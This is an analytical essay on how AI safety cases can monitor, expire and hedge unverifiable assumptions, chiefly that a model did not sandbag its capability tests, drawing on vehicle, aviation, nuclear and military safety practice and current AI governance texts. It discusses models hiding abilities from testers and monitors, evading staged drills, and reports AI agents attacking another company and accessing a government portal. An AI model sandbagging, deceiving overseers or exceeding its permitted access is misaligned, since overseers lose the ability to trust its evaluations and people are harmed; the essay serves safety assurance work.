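Much of the evidence in safety cases is currently behavioural, even in arguments about deception. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case depended heavily on behavioural evaluations, and recommended that it state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A safety-case author who cannot name any such behaviour could list the measurements they considered, so that a colleague with a new tool knows which to revisit.

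## Using indirect signals to monitor an assumption

A developer that cannot measure whether its model sandbagged may be able to measure something related, such as how many users get help that the test scores implied the model could not give. One confirmed case would be a good reason to doubt the scores. It is harder to say what a year without cases shows, and whether the developer may then call the assumption monitored. People who work on driverless cars, industrial accidents and military planning have developed ways to use such signals.

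### Claims, metrics and thresholds

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human intervention. It prescribes the topics a safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, but whoever writes the case still has to define what "safe" means (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which let engineers compare the case with what happens on the road.

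*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) describes an indicator as a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. The metric's values must come from measurement rather than theoretical calculation.

Slides by Koopman (2021) use the claim "System avoids pedestrians", which rests partly on the narrower claim that the car detects them. An engineer could measure what percentage of pedestrians one camera misses, but a figure of 1% means little alone because the car's other sensors may detect the people this camera misses. The engineer therefore has to set a threshold by working out how many of the camera's misses the whole car can tolerate. If the camera misses more, the claim is false and somebody has to repair the safety case. Ride smoothness is also worth measuring, but it isn't a safety performance indicator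 unless a safety claim depends on it.

Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that exactly met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of an incident in its first 10 million kilometres. An early incident is therefore a reason to look at the fleet's record but does not show that the claim is false.

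Missed pedestrians are a leading indicator because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm, whereas collisions, a lagging indicator, reveal it only afterwards. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The paper also spells out the standard's implicit reasoning, which is that engineers must choose enough indicators, collect and analyse breaches in time, and respond before anyone is hurt. They might respond by rewriting the safety case, updating the software or restricting the cars, from lowering their speed to taking the whole fleet off the road.

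A breach shows that the claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false without any breach. For example, a camera could meet its overall target while missing most people in wheelchairs. They propose further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to find such gaps. One flags an accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another flags new breaches that occur before the team has finished analysing the previous ones, which suggests that the team can't keep up.

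Meta-SPIs are useful when a problem eventually becomes visible elsewhere in the safety case. They help much less with sandbagging, because the developer may never trace any harm to it. Koopman and Kane's definition does not solve this, because a claim that nobody can measure has no safety performance indicator. They do not say what to do instead for such a claim.

### Warning signs for assumptions

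*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. For each indicator, Leveson asks the company to record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it is false. The company should plan that action in advance, because people who receive bad news under pressure tend to explain it away.

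One of Leveson's examples comes from NASA, which gave an independent technical authority responsibility for safety decisions after losing the space shuttle Columbia. This would work only if engineers brought their decisions to the authority, and they might start to work around it if reviews took too long. Leveson suggests measuring how long reviews take and investigating if the time rises significantly. Review time is an indirect signal, because engineers might wait for a slow review or bypass a fast one.

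Nancy Leveson argues that indicators should come from the assumptions behind a particular system, because decades of work on general indicators has made little progress. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

Leveson decides which assumptions need attention by asking whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's life. She doesn't ask how probable failure is, because she thinks such estimates are often unreliable for new technology. Her approach suits sandbagging, for which nobody has good probability estimates. The drawback is that many assumptions could plausibly fail. An early version of her method found 250 potential risks in NASA's new authority, though NASA could handle most of them without continual checks.

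Sometimes an assumption seems to have no warning sign only because nobody has looked for one. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of their collision-warning system had assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow it when air traffic control contradicted it. For a long time one airline had not done this, and apparently nobody had checked. Leveson recommends periodic audits, which could have found the problem before the accident. But an audit of a sandbagging model could run into the same difficulty as the original tests.

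Leveson believes that warning signs always precede a major accident, although people may recognise them only in hindsight, when it is too late to act on them. She recommends some form of protection for an assumption that could fail, and points out that engineers can often protect against a hazard without knowing all its causes. They can then monitor whether the protection works, even if they cannot monitor the assumption itself.

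### Planning without a signpost

Leveson borrowed some of her terms from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners can test an existing plan. They list its assumptions, pick out the important ones that could fail within the period the plan covers, and look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each.

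In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar illustrates the terms with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, a sign that an assumption may fail. Reserving a table is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption that a table will be free more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow their car is a hedging action, because it prepares you in case yours breaks down.

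Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be both unambiguous and genuine. One army plan assumed that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations intervened in a conflict, that would be some evidence against the assumption, but planners could not tell from one case, or even several, whether it had taken over that role, so they had to judge how many cases would be enough.

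A signpost is genuine if nobody has produced it to mislead. Genuineness matters more for sandbagging than for missed pedestrians, because the model produces much of the evidence about itself. If a model hides an ability in its test answers, it might also hide the ability in any written reasoning the developer reads.

The army planners also tried hard to find a single event that would clearly show that the assumption about America's role had failed, but they found none. Dewar and colleagues provide a decision procedure for such cases. If a warning will arrive early enough, planners can wait for it before acting. If no warning will arrive, they can still wait, as long as the action would work quickly enough once the assumption had clearly failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

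The procedure gives a developer reason to consider a hedge, such as a stronger safeguard, before release, even if it could switch on a filter for cyber requests within a day of learning that its model had sandbagged. The developer might never learn this, because the model could go on hiding its cyber ability and the assumption would never clearly fail. The ability might also first appear during an attack, when the filter would come too late to stop it.

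### How much a silent year is worth

None of this settles whether an assumption with only an indirect signal counts as monitored. Koopman and Kane give some support for counting it, since they hold that an indicator within its threshold supports its claim. Ratiu and colleagues warn that the indicator could miss an unacceptable number of violations. Dewar and colleagues want a clear indication, but allow planners to combine several unclear ones. Leveson would use signals as indirect as review times. These views are compatible if the absence of a warning can support an assumption without showing that it is true, in which case what matters is how much support it provides.

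Safety engineers already use measurements to revise estimates of risk. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect safety indicators to the risk model behind a safety case, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A developer can similarly use measurements to revise how much they doubt an assumption.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model sandbagged. If it did, a signal has a 20% chance of revealing this each quarter, independently of earlier quarters. The signal never gives a false alarm. Among 1,000 developers in this position, the assumption that the model did not sandbag would be false for 100 and true for 900.

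Each of the 100 cases with a false assumption has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of producing no signal in four quarters. After a year, about 41 of them will have produced no signal, along with the 900 cases whose assumption is true. The assumption is therefore false in about 4.4% of the 941 cases without a signal, down from 10% of all cases at the start.

But the signal may not cover every way in which the assumption could be false. A model might hide an ability from testers but reveal it to users, whose reports could expose it, or it might hide the ability from everyone. If the developer thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, 50 of the 100 false cases can never produce the signal. After a year, those 50 remain along with about 20 of the others, so the doubt falls only to about 7.3%. However long the developer waits, the 50 will remain beside the 900 true cases,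 which keeps the doubt above about 5.3%.

| Silent quarters | Doubt if the signal can reveal every way of being false | Doubt if half are invisible to it | Doubt if all are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 10% |

A developer that wrongly believed its signal covered everything would report a doubt of 0.1% after five years, when the correct figure was about fifty times as high. The developer could not detect the mistake from the signal, because it would expect silence whether or not the signal covered everything.

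The calculation also favours the signal by assuming no false alarms. Users may claim to have had dangerous help from a model when they could have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose such claims have a 10% chance of setting off the alarm in any quarter even if the model did not sandbag, and the chance of an alarm if the assumption is false is still 20%. One alarm in the first quarter would then raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to only about 18%. This signal would not meet the definition of a safety performance indicator, since a breach would leave the assumption more likely to be true than false. An alarm could still be a sensible reason to investigate.

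The 20% figure needs a basis. For driverless cars, Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading metrics with what lagging metrics later showed. If cars keep hitting pedestrians even though their cameras seldom miss them, the engineers learn that the camera metric is a poor guide to collisions. A developer has no similar record of predictions and outcomes for sandbagging.

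Trials on models trained to underperform, like those for interpretability tools, could give a rough figure. They would not measure the share of the remaining possibilities that the signal misses, and in the example that share matters more than the 20% after a few years.

### Alarms that arrive late

Two incidents in 2026 show that the absence of reported problems can be misleading even when an assumption is observable in principle. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were likely responsible.

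On July 15 the attack was over, but OpenAI had not yet connected it with its agents. Anyone reviewing a safety case that day would have had no confirmed breach of an assumption such as "our agents do not attack other companies", although the assumption was already false. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI made the connection. A developer cannot count on such a disclosure, since a victim may not notice an attack or may decide not to report it.

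The delay was longer in the other incident. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal on June 18, at least six weeks earlier.

These delays are long compared with what a safety case may require. The cyber-misuse argument that Barrett and colleagues examined allowed seven days for the whole response, from detecting an attack to taking the system offline. OpenAI took a week from the end of the Hugging Face attack just to identify its agents' likely part in it. Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and they may understate it because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered.

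Delay also makes silence weaker evidence. If news of a failure takes a quarter to arrive, silence in the latest quarter provides no evidence, because any alarm from that quarter would not have arrived yet. In the simplest version of the example, a silent year then counts as only three quarters, and the doubt falls to about 5.4% instead of 4.4%. A longer delay could matter more for safety than this small difference suggests, because people keep using the system until the news arrives.

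### Signals that weaken

A signal that works when a system is deployed may later stop working. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, staff turned off the refrigeration for a dangerous chemical and raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound. Leveson notes that raising the alarm temperature removed the chance of an early warning. The chemical leaked in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Before the leak, a silent alarm would have shown only that the temperature was below the new threshold.

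AI developers may lose a signal without anyone deciding to weaken it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor, which makes that reasoning a less dependable source of warnings.

Suppose the signal in the example has a 20% chance of exposing sandbagging in each of the first two quarters, but a new version of the model cuts the chance to 5% in each of the next two. After four quarters in which the signal reveals no sandbagging, the doubt is about 6.0%, but a developer that had not noticed the change would still calculate 4.4%.

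The usual precaution is to test the monitoring as well as the system. For the assumption about agents attacking other companies, a developer could stage a harmless breach without telling the people on watch, then record whether they noticed and how long they took. It could repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model or the monitoring. Such drills are most useful for failures that resemble the staged one, and would help little if the model recognised the drill and behaved differently as a result.

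### Before writing "monitored"

Describing an assumption as "monitored" is ambiguous. It could mean that an alarm would sound within a day if the assumption failed, or that somebody reads complaints in the hope that one will be relevant. A reader who sees only the word will probably assume something closer to the first.

A safety case should therefore state several things before it calls an assumption monitored:

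- what quantity somebody measures, and what value would count as a warning
- which ways of being false the signal could reveal, and which it could not
- how likely it is to reveal them in a given period, and what evidence supports that estimate
- how long the news would take to reach someone with the authority to act, and whether the action could then prevent the harm
- what could weaken the signal, and when somebody last tested it
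- how much doubt would remain after a year of silence

The developer may have to answer some of these questions with a wide range or admit that it does not know. Even that is useful, because a developer that cannot say what share of failures the signal would miss has no grounds for lowering its doubt each quarter as if the share were zero.

Even rough estimates can change the label. In the sandbagging example, the developer could split the assumption into two. The first is that the model is not hiding an ability from testers that it would reveal to users. Users might report such an ability, so the developer could record this assumption as monitored, along with the chance of detection and the expected delay. The second is that the model is not hiding an ability from both testers and users. User reports would not reveal such an ability, so the developer should record this assumption as unmonitored,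 even after many quarters without a report.

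## Giving an assumption an expiry date

An assumption that a developer records as unmonitored may stay in the safety case for as long as the model is in use, because nothing will prompt anyone to remove it. The developer can limit this by giving the assumption an expiry date, after which the safety case may rely on it only if someone with the authority to renew it does so. The EU, California and two leading AI companies have set schedules for reviewing safety documents, but a company can update a document on time and carry every assumption over unchanged.

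### Dates and events

An event or a set date can trigger a review of a safety case. If a manufacturer changes an insulin pump's software in March, a review planned for December would come too late, so the change itself should trigger one. Event triggers also save work, since nobody has to reopen a case when nothing has changed.

Expiry triggers tied to an event work only if somebody notices the event, and a model that sandbagged may never produce a noticeable one. A fixed date is the fallback when no event would be seen, because it applies without anyone having to observe anything.

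An expiry date guarantees a review, but the review may miss that the assumption has become false. Suppose a developer reviews an assumption every six months, and it becomes false at a random time without anyone noticing. If every review is certain to catch the failure, the developer relies on the false assumption for three months on average. If each review has only an even chance of catching it, the average rises to nine months, because on average one review misses it first. If no review can catch it, reviewing more often makes no difference.

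Older industries use both triggers. Nuclear plant operators in many countries carry out a periodic safety review about every ten years, comparing the plant with current standards and looking for signs of ageing. In Britain, companies holding large quantities of dangerous chemicals must review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. These intervals suit plants in which steel corrodes slowly and standards change over years, but they would be far too long for a technology whose abilities can double in months.

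Fixed dates also help companies to plan. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for AI gave this as a reason to review the code regularly. They suggested a review every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the EU's AI Office to a review at least that often.

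### What the AI schedules renew

The EU code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online edition of the final text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets that code and California's law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

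The Californian law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The schedule is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

| Text | What happens on a date | What happens after an event |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with three exemptions | The company updates the report if it has grounds to think its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |
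| OpenAI | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update that report | OpenAI updates the report on similar grounds, and may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model |
| Anthropic | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months | Anthropic analyses a model separately if it is significantly more capable, or poses significantly greater risks, than those already analysed |
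| SB 53 | A large developer reviews its general safety framework at least once a year | A developer publishes a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model |

None of these schedules makes an assumption lapse on its date. A company that missed the date would break a promise or the law, but the safety argument and the model would stay in use. The EU code comes closest to a lapse. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

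The code does let companies set their own expiry dates. In each report, they must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and they must update the report if one of them occurs. A company could list "twelve months pass without a new test for sandbagging" as a condition. The code does not require this, and companies may prefer conditions that are less likely to occur.

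One of the code's exemptions is a problem for unmonitorable assumptions. A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) have not changed since the last report. This is reasonable if the last report was right. But a company whose model sandbagged before release and has not changed since would also qualify, and could skip the scheduled update even though the model's behaviour may never trigger an unscheduled one. The code partly makes up for this by treating a material improvement in evaluation methods as grounds for an update, so a good new test for sandbagging should lead to one, provided the company agrees that the improvement is material.

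OpenAI's wording is looser than the code's. Under the code, a company must send the AI Office an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, whereas OpenAI promises only to determine whether an update is needed. Its version of the exemption also mentions only material changes in capabilities. A model that had become more inclined to deceive but no more capable would therefore seem to be exempt, although OpenAI also promises an update if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI presents its framework as a summary of how it follows the code, so it presumably must still meet the stricter requirements in Europe.

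Anthropic requires more looking back. Each Risk Report must cover any noteworthy ways the company's safeguards departed from those described in the previous report. It must also review certain decisions to use models inside the company and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given new information. This review could expose a bad assumption, but the people writing it work for the company that made the decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency and notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

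SB 53's yearly review is the least likely to reach a particular assumption, because it covers a developer's general methods. The EU code has a similar review every twelve months, or sooner if somebody doubts that the framework is adequate, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Californian developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Officials there could question an assumption, but the law relies mainly on disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) raises the question of whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure is a weak response to an assumption that cannot be monitored, because publishing the assumption again does not test it.

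### How long a claim stays valid

A schedule sets when a company will re-examine a claim, but it doesn't justify relying on the claim until then. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommended that reviewers obtain both the period for which a safety case is valid and a justification for that period.

Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals and sets an "alert threshold" below each capability level it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level too. This worried the reviewers because developers are working to improve some of the abilities involved. For example, better situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) makes a model more useful as a product but may also make it better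 at scheming. The company's ordinary work could therefore shorten the time for which its safety claim holds.

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues discussed the same problem under the name "capability growth inside the claim window". In their example, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants to claim that its AI coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The claim covers any updates to the agent during that time, but tests on the first day show little about a version introduced a month later.

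They attach the claim to a stated configuration, which consists of the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, RobotCorp has to repeat its evaluation. Until the agent passes, it can suggest changes to the product's code but cannot merge them. RobotCorp therefore keeps the claim up to date during the three months instead of assuming that nothing will change. Barrett and colleagues compare this to the duties that UL 4600 and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 impose when a company modifies a system.

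This is much closer to a real expiry than the schedules above, because the agent loses a permission unless somebody renews it. It works only for changes RobotCorp can see. If the supplier changed the model without changing its version number, the configuration would look the same and the agent would keep its permission.

Expiry also cannot undo what a system did while the assumption was in force. Suspending the agent would leave any faulty code in the robots RobotCorp had already sold, and RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of its robots. Barrett and colleagues therefore add an audit of those robots if RobotCorp confirms that the agent was scheming, and a recall if the audit fails. A developer that had published a model's weights could not recall the copies.

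### Deriving an interval from a safety margin

Suppose a safety case argues that a serious cyberattack would require a model able to complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Tests show that the developer's best model can manage tasks of two hours. The margin is fourfold, so two doublings of capability would use it up. In general:

time until the margin runs out = doubling time × log₂(margin)

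METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a longer doubling time of about 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

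| Margin | If capability doubles every four months | If capability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 months | about 3 months |
| Fourfold | 8 months | about 6 months |
| Eightfold | 12 months | about 9 months |

The same calculation applies to Google DeepMind's assumption. If an alert threshold were at half the dangerous level, a model just below the threshold would have a little more than a twofold margin. At these rates the margin would last three or four months, so testing every six months would be too infrequent.

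The doubling times are rough estimates. METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days, which would make a fourfold margin last nearly 13 months. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours with its current tasks unreliable, and by May its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A developer of the strongest models may therefore be unable to measure its margin this way. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the trend may not apply to other abilities, such as deceiving an overseer.

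These doubling times compare successive models, so they suit a claim that covers future versions, like RobotCorp's or Google DeepMind's. A model does not double in ability once its developer stops training it, but people can still get more from it by giving it better tools and instructions. For this reason OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do in the real world. The margin for a released model shrinks as those techniques improve, at a rate that METR's trend does not measure.

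The calculation also assumes that the test scores reflect the model's true ability. If the model in the example had sandbagged and could manage four-hour tasks, the margin would be twofold and the interval would be half as long. If it could manage eight-hour tasks, there would be no margin. A developer therefore cannot use this formula to decide how long to rely on the assumption that the model did not sandbag, because the formula depends on that assumption.

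### Deriving an interval from growing doubt

Other assumptions fail suddenly instead of wearing away. The pump's manufacturer might assume that its supplier still uses the plastic that the engineers tested. Suppose the manufacturer starts with a 2% doubt about this, and there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier changes the plastic without telling anyone. The probability that the assumption is still true after *t* years is then:

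0.98 × 0.9ᵗ

If the manufacturer is willing to tolerate a 5% doubt, the assumption should expire when this probability falls to 0.95:

*t* = ln(0.95 / 0.98) / ln(0.9) ≈ 0.295 years

That is about three and a half months. With a 5% yearly chance of failure, the interval would be about seven months, and with a 20% chance it would be less than two months.

If the manufacturer tests a fresh sample of the plastic at each renewal, it can bring the doubt back to about 2%. If somebody only signs a form, the doubt continues to rise from 5%. After a year of renewals by signature, it would be nearly 12%, although the file would show that every review took place on time.

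The calculated interval is only as accurate as the estimate of the yearly failure rate. A manufacturer may be able to estimate that rate from purchasing records that show how often suppliers change materials. An AI developer will seldom have a comparable record for assumptions about its models, so it might do better to calculate the interval for several plausible rates and use one of the shorter results.

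### Assumptions that were true or false from the start

The assumption about the plastic can become false after the pump goes on sale, but whether a model sandbagged on a particular test last spring is a fact about the past and can't change. If a developer thought at release that there was a 5% chance the model had sandbagged, and has learned nothing since, the chance is still 5% ten years later. The formula for growing doubt would never give an expiry date, because the yearly failure rate is zero.

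The two kinds are easy to confuse because one sentence can contain both. "The list of hazards is complete" may have been false when the engineers wrote it, or it may become false later, for instance when patients start to control their pumps with a new type of phone. "Our models do not sandbag" is similar if it covers future models, because each new model could make it false. A developer should split such statements, as it would split an assumption that a signal can only partly monitor. It can then calculate an interval for the part that decays and choose a date for the other part on different grounds.

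One of those grounds is the amount of use. Suppose the model would do the same expected harm each month if the assumption were false. If the developer's doubt about the assumption stays at 5%, a year of use still carries twelve times the expected harm of one month, and it exposes many more people to that risk. An expiry date limits this exposure only if the developer stops or restricts use when the date arrives.

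The other ground for choosing the date is how soon better evidence might become available. A developer should review the assumption as soon as it hears of a new test for sandbagging, but people miss papers and put off awkward work. An expiry date obliges someone to check for new tests. The EU code requires companies to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, which could help in choosing the date. A developer that plans to improve its tests in four months could make the assumption expire then.

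### Whether renewal is only a new signature

The main objection to expiry dates is that a developer can renew an assumption without new evidence. If the assumption was true or false from the start, renewal does not change the probability that it is true. Renewal may also do harm, because a reader could mistake six renewals for six successful tests.

The developer can make renewal harder by requiring a fresh argument each time, in which the people renewing the assumption state what they have looked for since the last expiry date, what they found, and why the old reasons still apply. They would have to check for new test methods before writing "no change". This would catch some assumptions that people had stopped thinking about, but a determined team could reword the old argument every six months.

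A new reviewer is a better safeguard, because someone who did not write the old argument may see its mistakes. For example, the developer might have tried to draw out the model's hidden abilities by training it on tasks too easy to reveal them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a new reviewer finds such mistakes half the time. If she finds none, the chance falls to about 5.3%. If the next reviewer has the same background and would miss the same mistakes, his review does not lower the chance further. Even an argument without mistakes may leave considerable doubt about the model.

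Anthropic's rules for external review would suit this purpose. They require reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead and to have no financial interest in the company. But the policy guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. Anthropic could therefore publish many reports without a full external review.

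The most effective reply to the objection is to make restriction the default, so that the developer has to add a safeguard or limit access if nobody renews the assumption in time. The product team then has to persuade somebody else that the assumption should be renewed, instead of a worried employee having to persuade executives to restrict a profitable product. The evidence is the same in both cases, but under the default a lack of evidence counts against the people who want to keep relying on the assumption.

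Executives could defeat an expiry date by extending it at the last minute, so someone outside the product team should decide whether to renew the assumption, and the developer should limit how many times it can be renewed on the same evidence. The developer also has to choose and test in advance the restriction that will apply if the assumption expires. If that restriction is a filter that has never worked properly, everyone will have a good reason to grant another extension.

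An assumption that has reached its last permitted renewal may not belong in the safety case. RobotCorp's case at first contained an assumption, inherited from Google DeepMind, that human oversight would work as well on AI systems as on employees. No measurement gave evidence for or against it, so Barrett and colleagues replaced it with a claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that RobotCorp's checks would catch before anyone merged the code. RobotCorp could measure that share again at every renewal.

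## Planning as if the assumption were false

An expiry date makes a developer reconsider an assumption, but people use the system in the meantime, and the assumption may have been false from the start. When nobody can check an assumption that the safety case depends on, a more cautious developer plans from the first day as if it were false and chooses safeguards that would be enough in that case. Hawkins and colleagues describe four responses to an assurance deficit. Since no further evidence is available, the developer is left with changing the design and changing the conditions of use.

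Suppose a developer wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone uses its model for a serious cyberattack. The model scored badly on cyber tests. If the scores reflect what it can do, the risk is negligible. But the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model sandbagged, and in that case puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 20%.

| What the developer does | Chance of an attack if the model sandbagged | Overall chance, given a 5% doubt |
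|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without a filter | 20% | 1% |
| Adds a filter that stops nine attacks in ten | 2% | 0.1% |
| Adds a filter that stops 199 attacks in 200 | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The weaker filter meets the target only if the 5% estimate of sandbagging is right. If 20% were a fairer estimate, the overall chance would be 0.4%, four times the target. The stronger filter meets the target even if the model certainly sandbagged, so the safety case doesn't depend on the 5% estimate. However, that filter can let through only one attack in 200, instead of one in ten.

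### What a small doubt does to a strong claim

Engineers sometimes try to handle doubt by claiming less than they believe. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that people seemed at one stage to argue roughly that, because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much confidence this argument needs.

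Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Call the doubt *x*, here 0.01, and the claimed failure probability *y*, here 0.0001. The expert has not said how bad the system might be if the claim is wrong, or how much better than *y* it might be if the claim is right. Bishop and colleagues therefore take the most pessimistic beliefs that fit. If the claim is right, the system fails with probability exactly *y*, and if it is wrong, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

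(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For this expert, that is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101, so 99% confidence in a figure of 1 in 10,000 supports a claim of only about 1 in 100.

| Confidence that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands | Failure probability the expert can safely claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10 |
| 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 99.91% | about 1 in 1,000 |
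| 99.99% | about 1 in 5,000 |

The Sizewell argument would therefore have needed about 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure, which is far more than "reasonably confident". Choosing an even stronger figure hardly helps. An expert who is 99% confident in one failure in a million demands can still claim only about 1 in 100, because the claimed probability of failure can never be smaller than the expert's doubt, which here is 1%.

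Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when an expert has only prior beliefs. It improves quickly once the system has worked without failing, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. In one example, an expert who starts with 99% confidence in a figure of 1 in 2,000 can safely claim about 1 in 95. After one successful demand, the expert can claim about 1 in 330, and after 50, about 1 in 1,700. The claim never gets better than 1 in 2,000, however long the record, unless the expert also thought at the start that the system might have no faults.

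Like the 3/*n* rule, this improvement depends on people noticing every failure and on the demands resembling real use, so it does not help with sandbagging. The developer remains in the same position as the expert before the first demand, and with a 5% doubt cannot support a claim better than about 5%.

The bound is this strict because it treats failure as certain if the assumption is false. Safeguards can make failure less likely in that case, even if the developer cannot reduce the doubt. If *s* is the chance of harm when the assumption is false but the safeguards are in place, the total becomes (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *s*. If *x* is 5% and *s* is 1%, the second term falls from 5% to 0.05%. Worst-case treatment sets *x* to 1, which leaves only *s*. The developer then has to show that *s* is small, but no longer has to argue about *x*.

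### When developers could not rule out a capability

AI companies have applied a version of this rule since at least May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model needs these protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this. But the model had done clearly better on the relevant tests than an earlier one, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Its policy already required ASL-3 protections for any model that Anthropic had not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

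The precaution led Anthropic to block help with biological weapons using classifiers, which are separate language models that read requests and answers in real time. Anthropic also used slower monitors to check conversations afterwards, offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and allowed exemptions for vetted organisations doing legitimate work. It used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that define it. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made them harder to copy unnoticed.

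A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum post, wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. There was no difference for users on the day of release, but Anthropic could later remove the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

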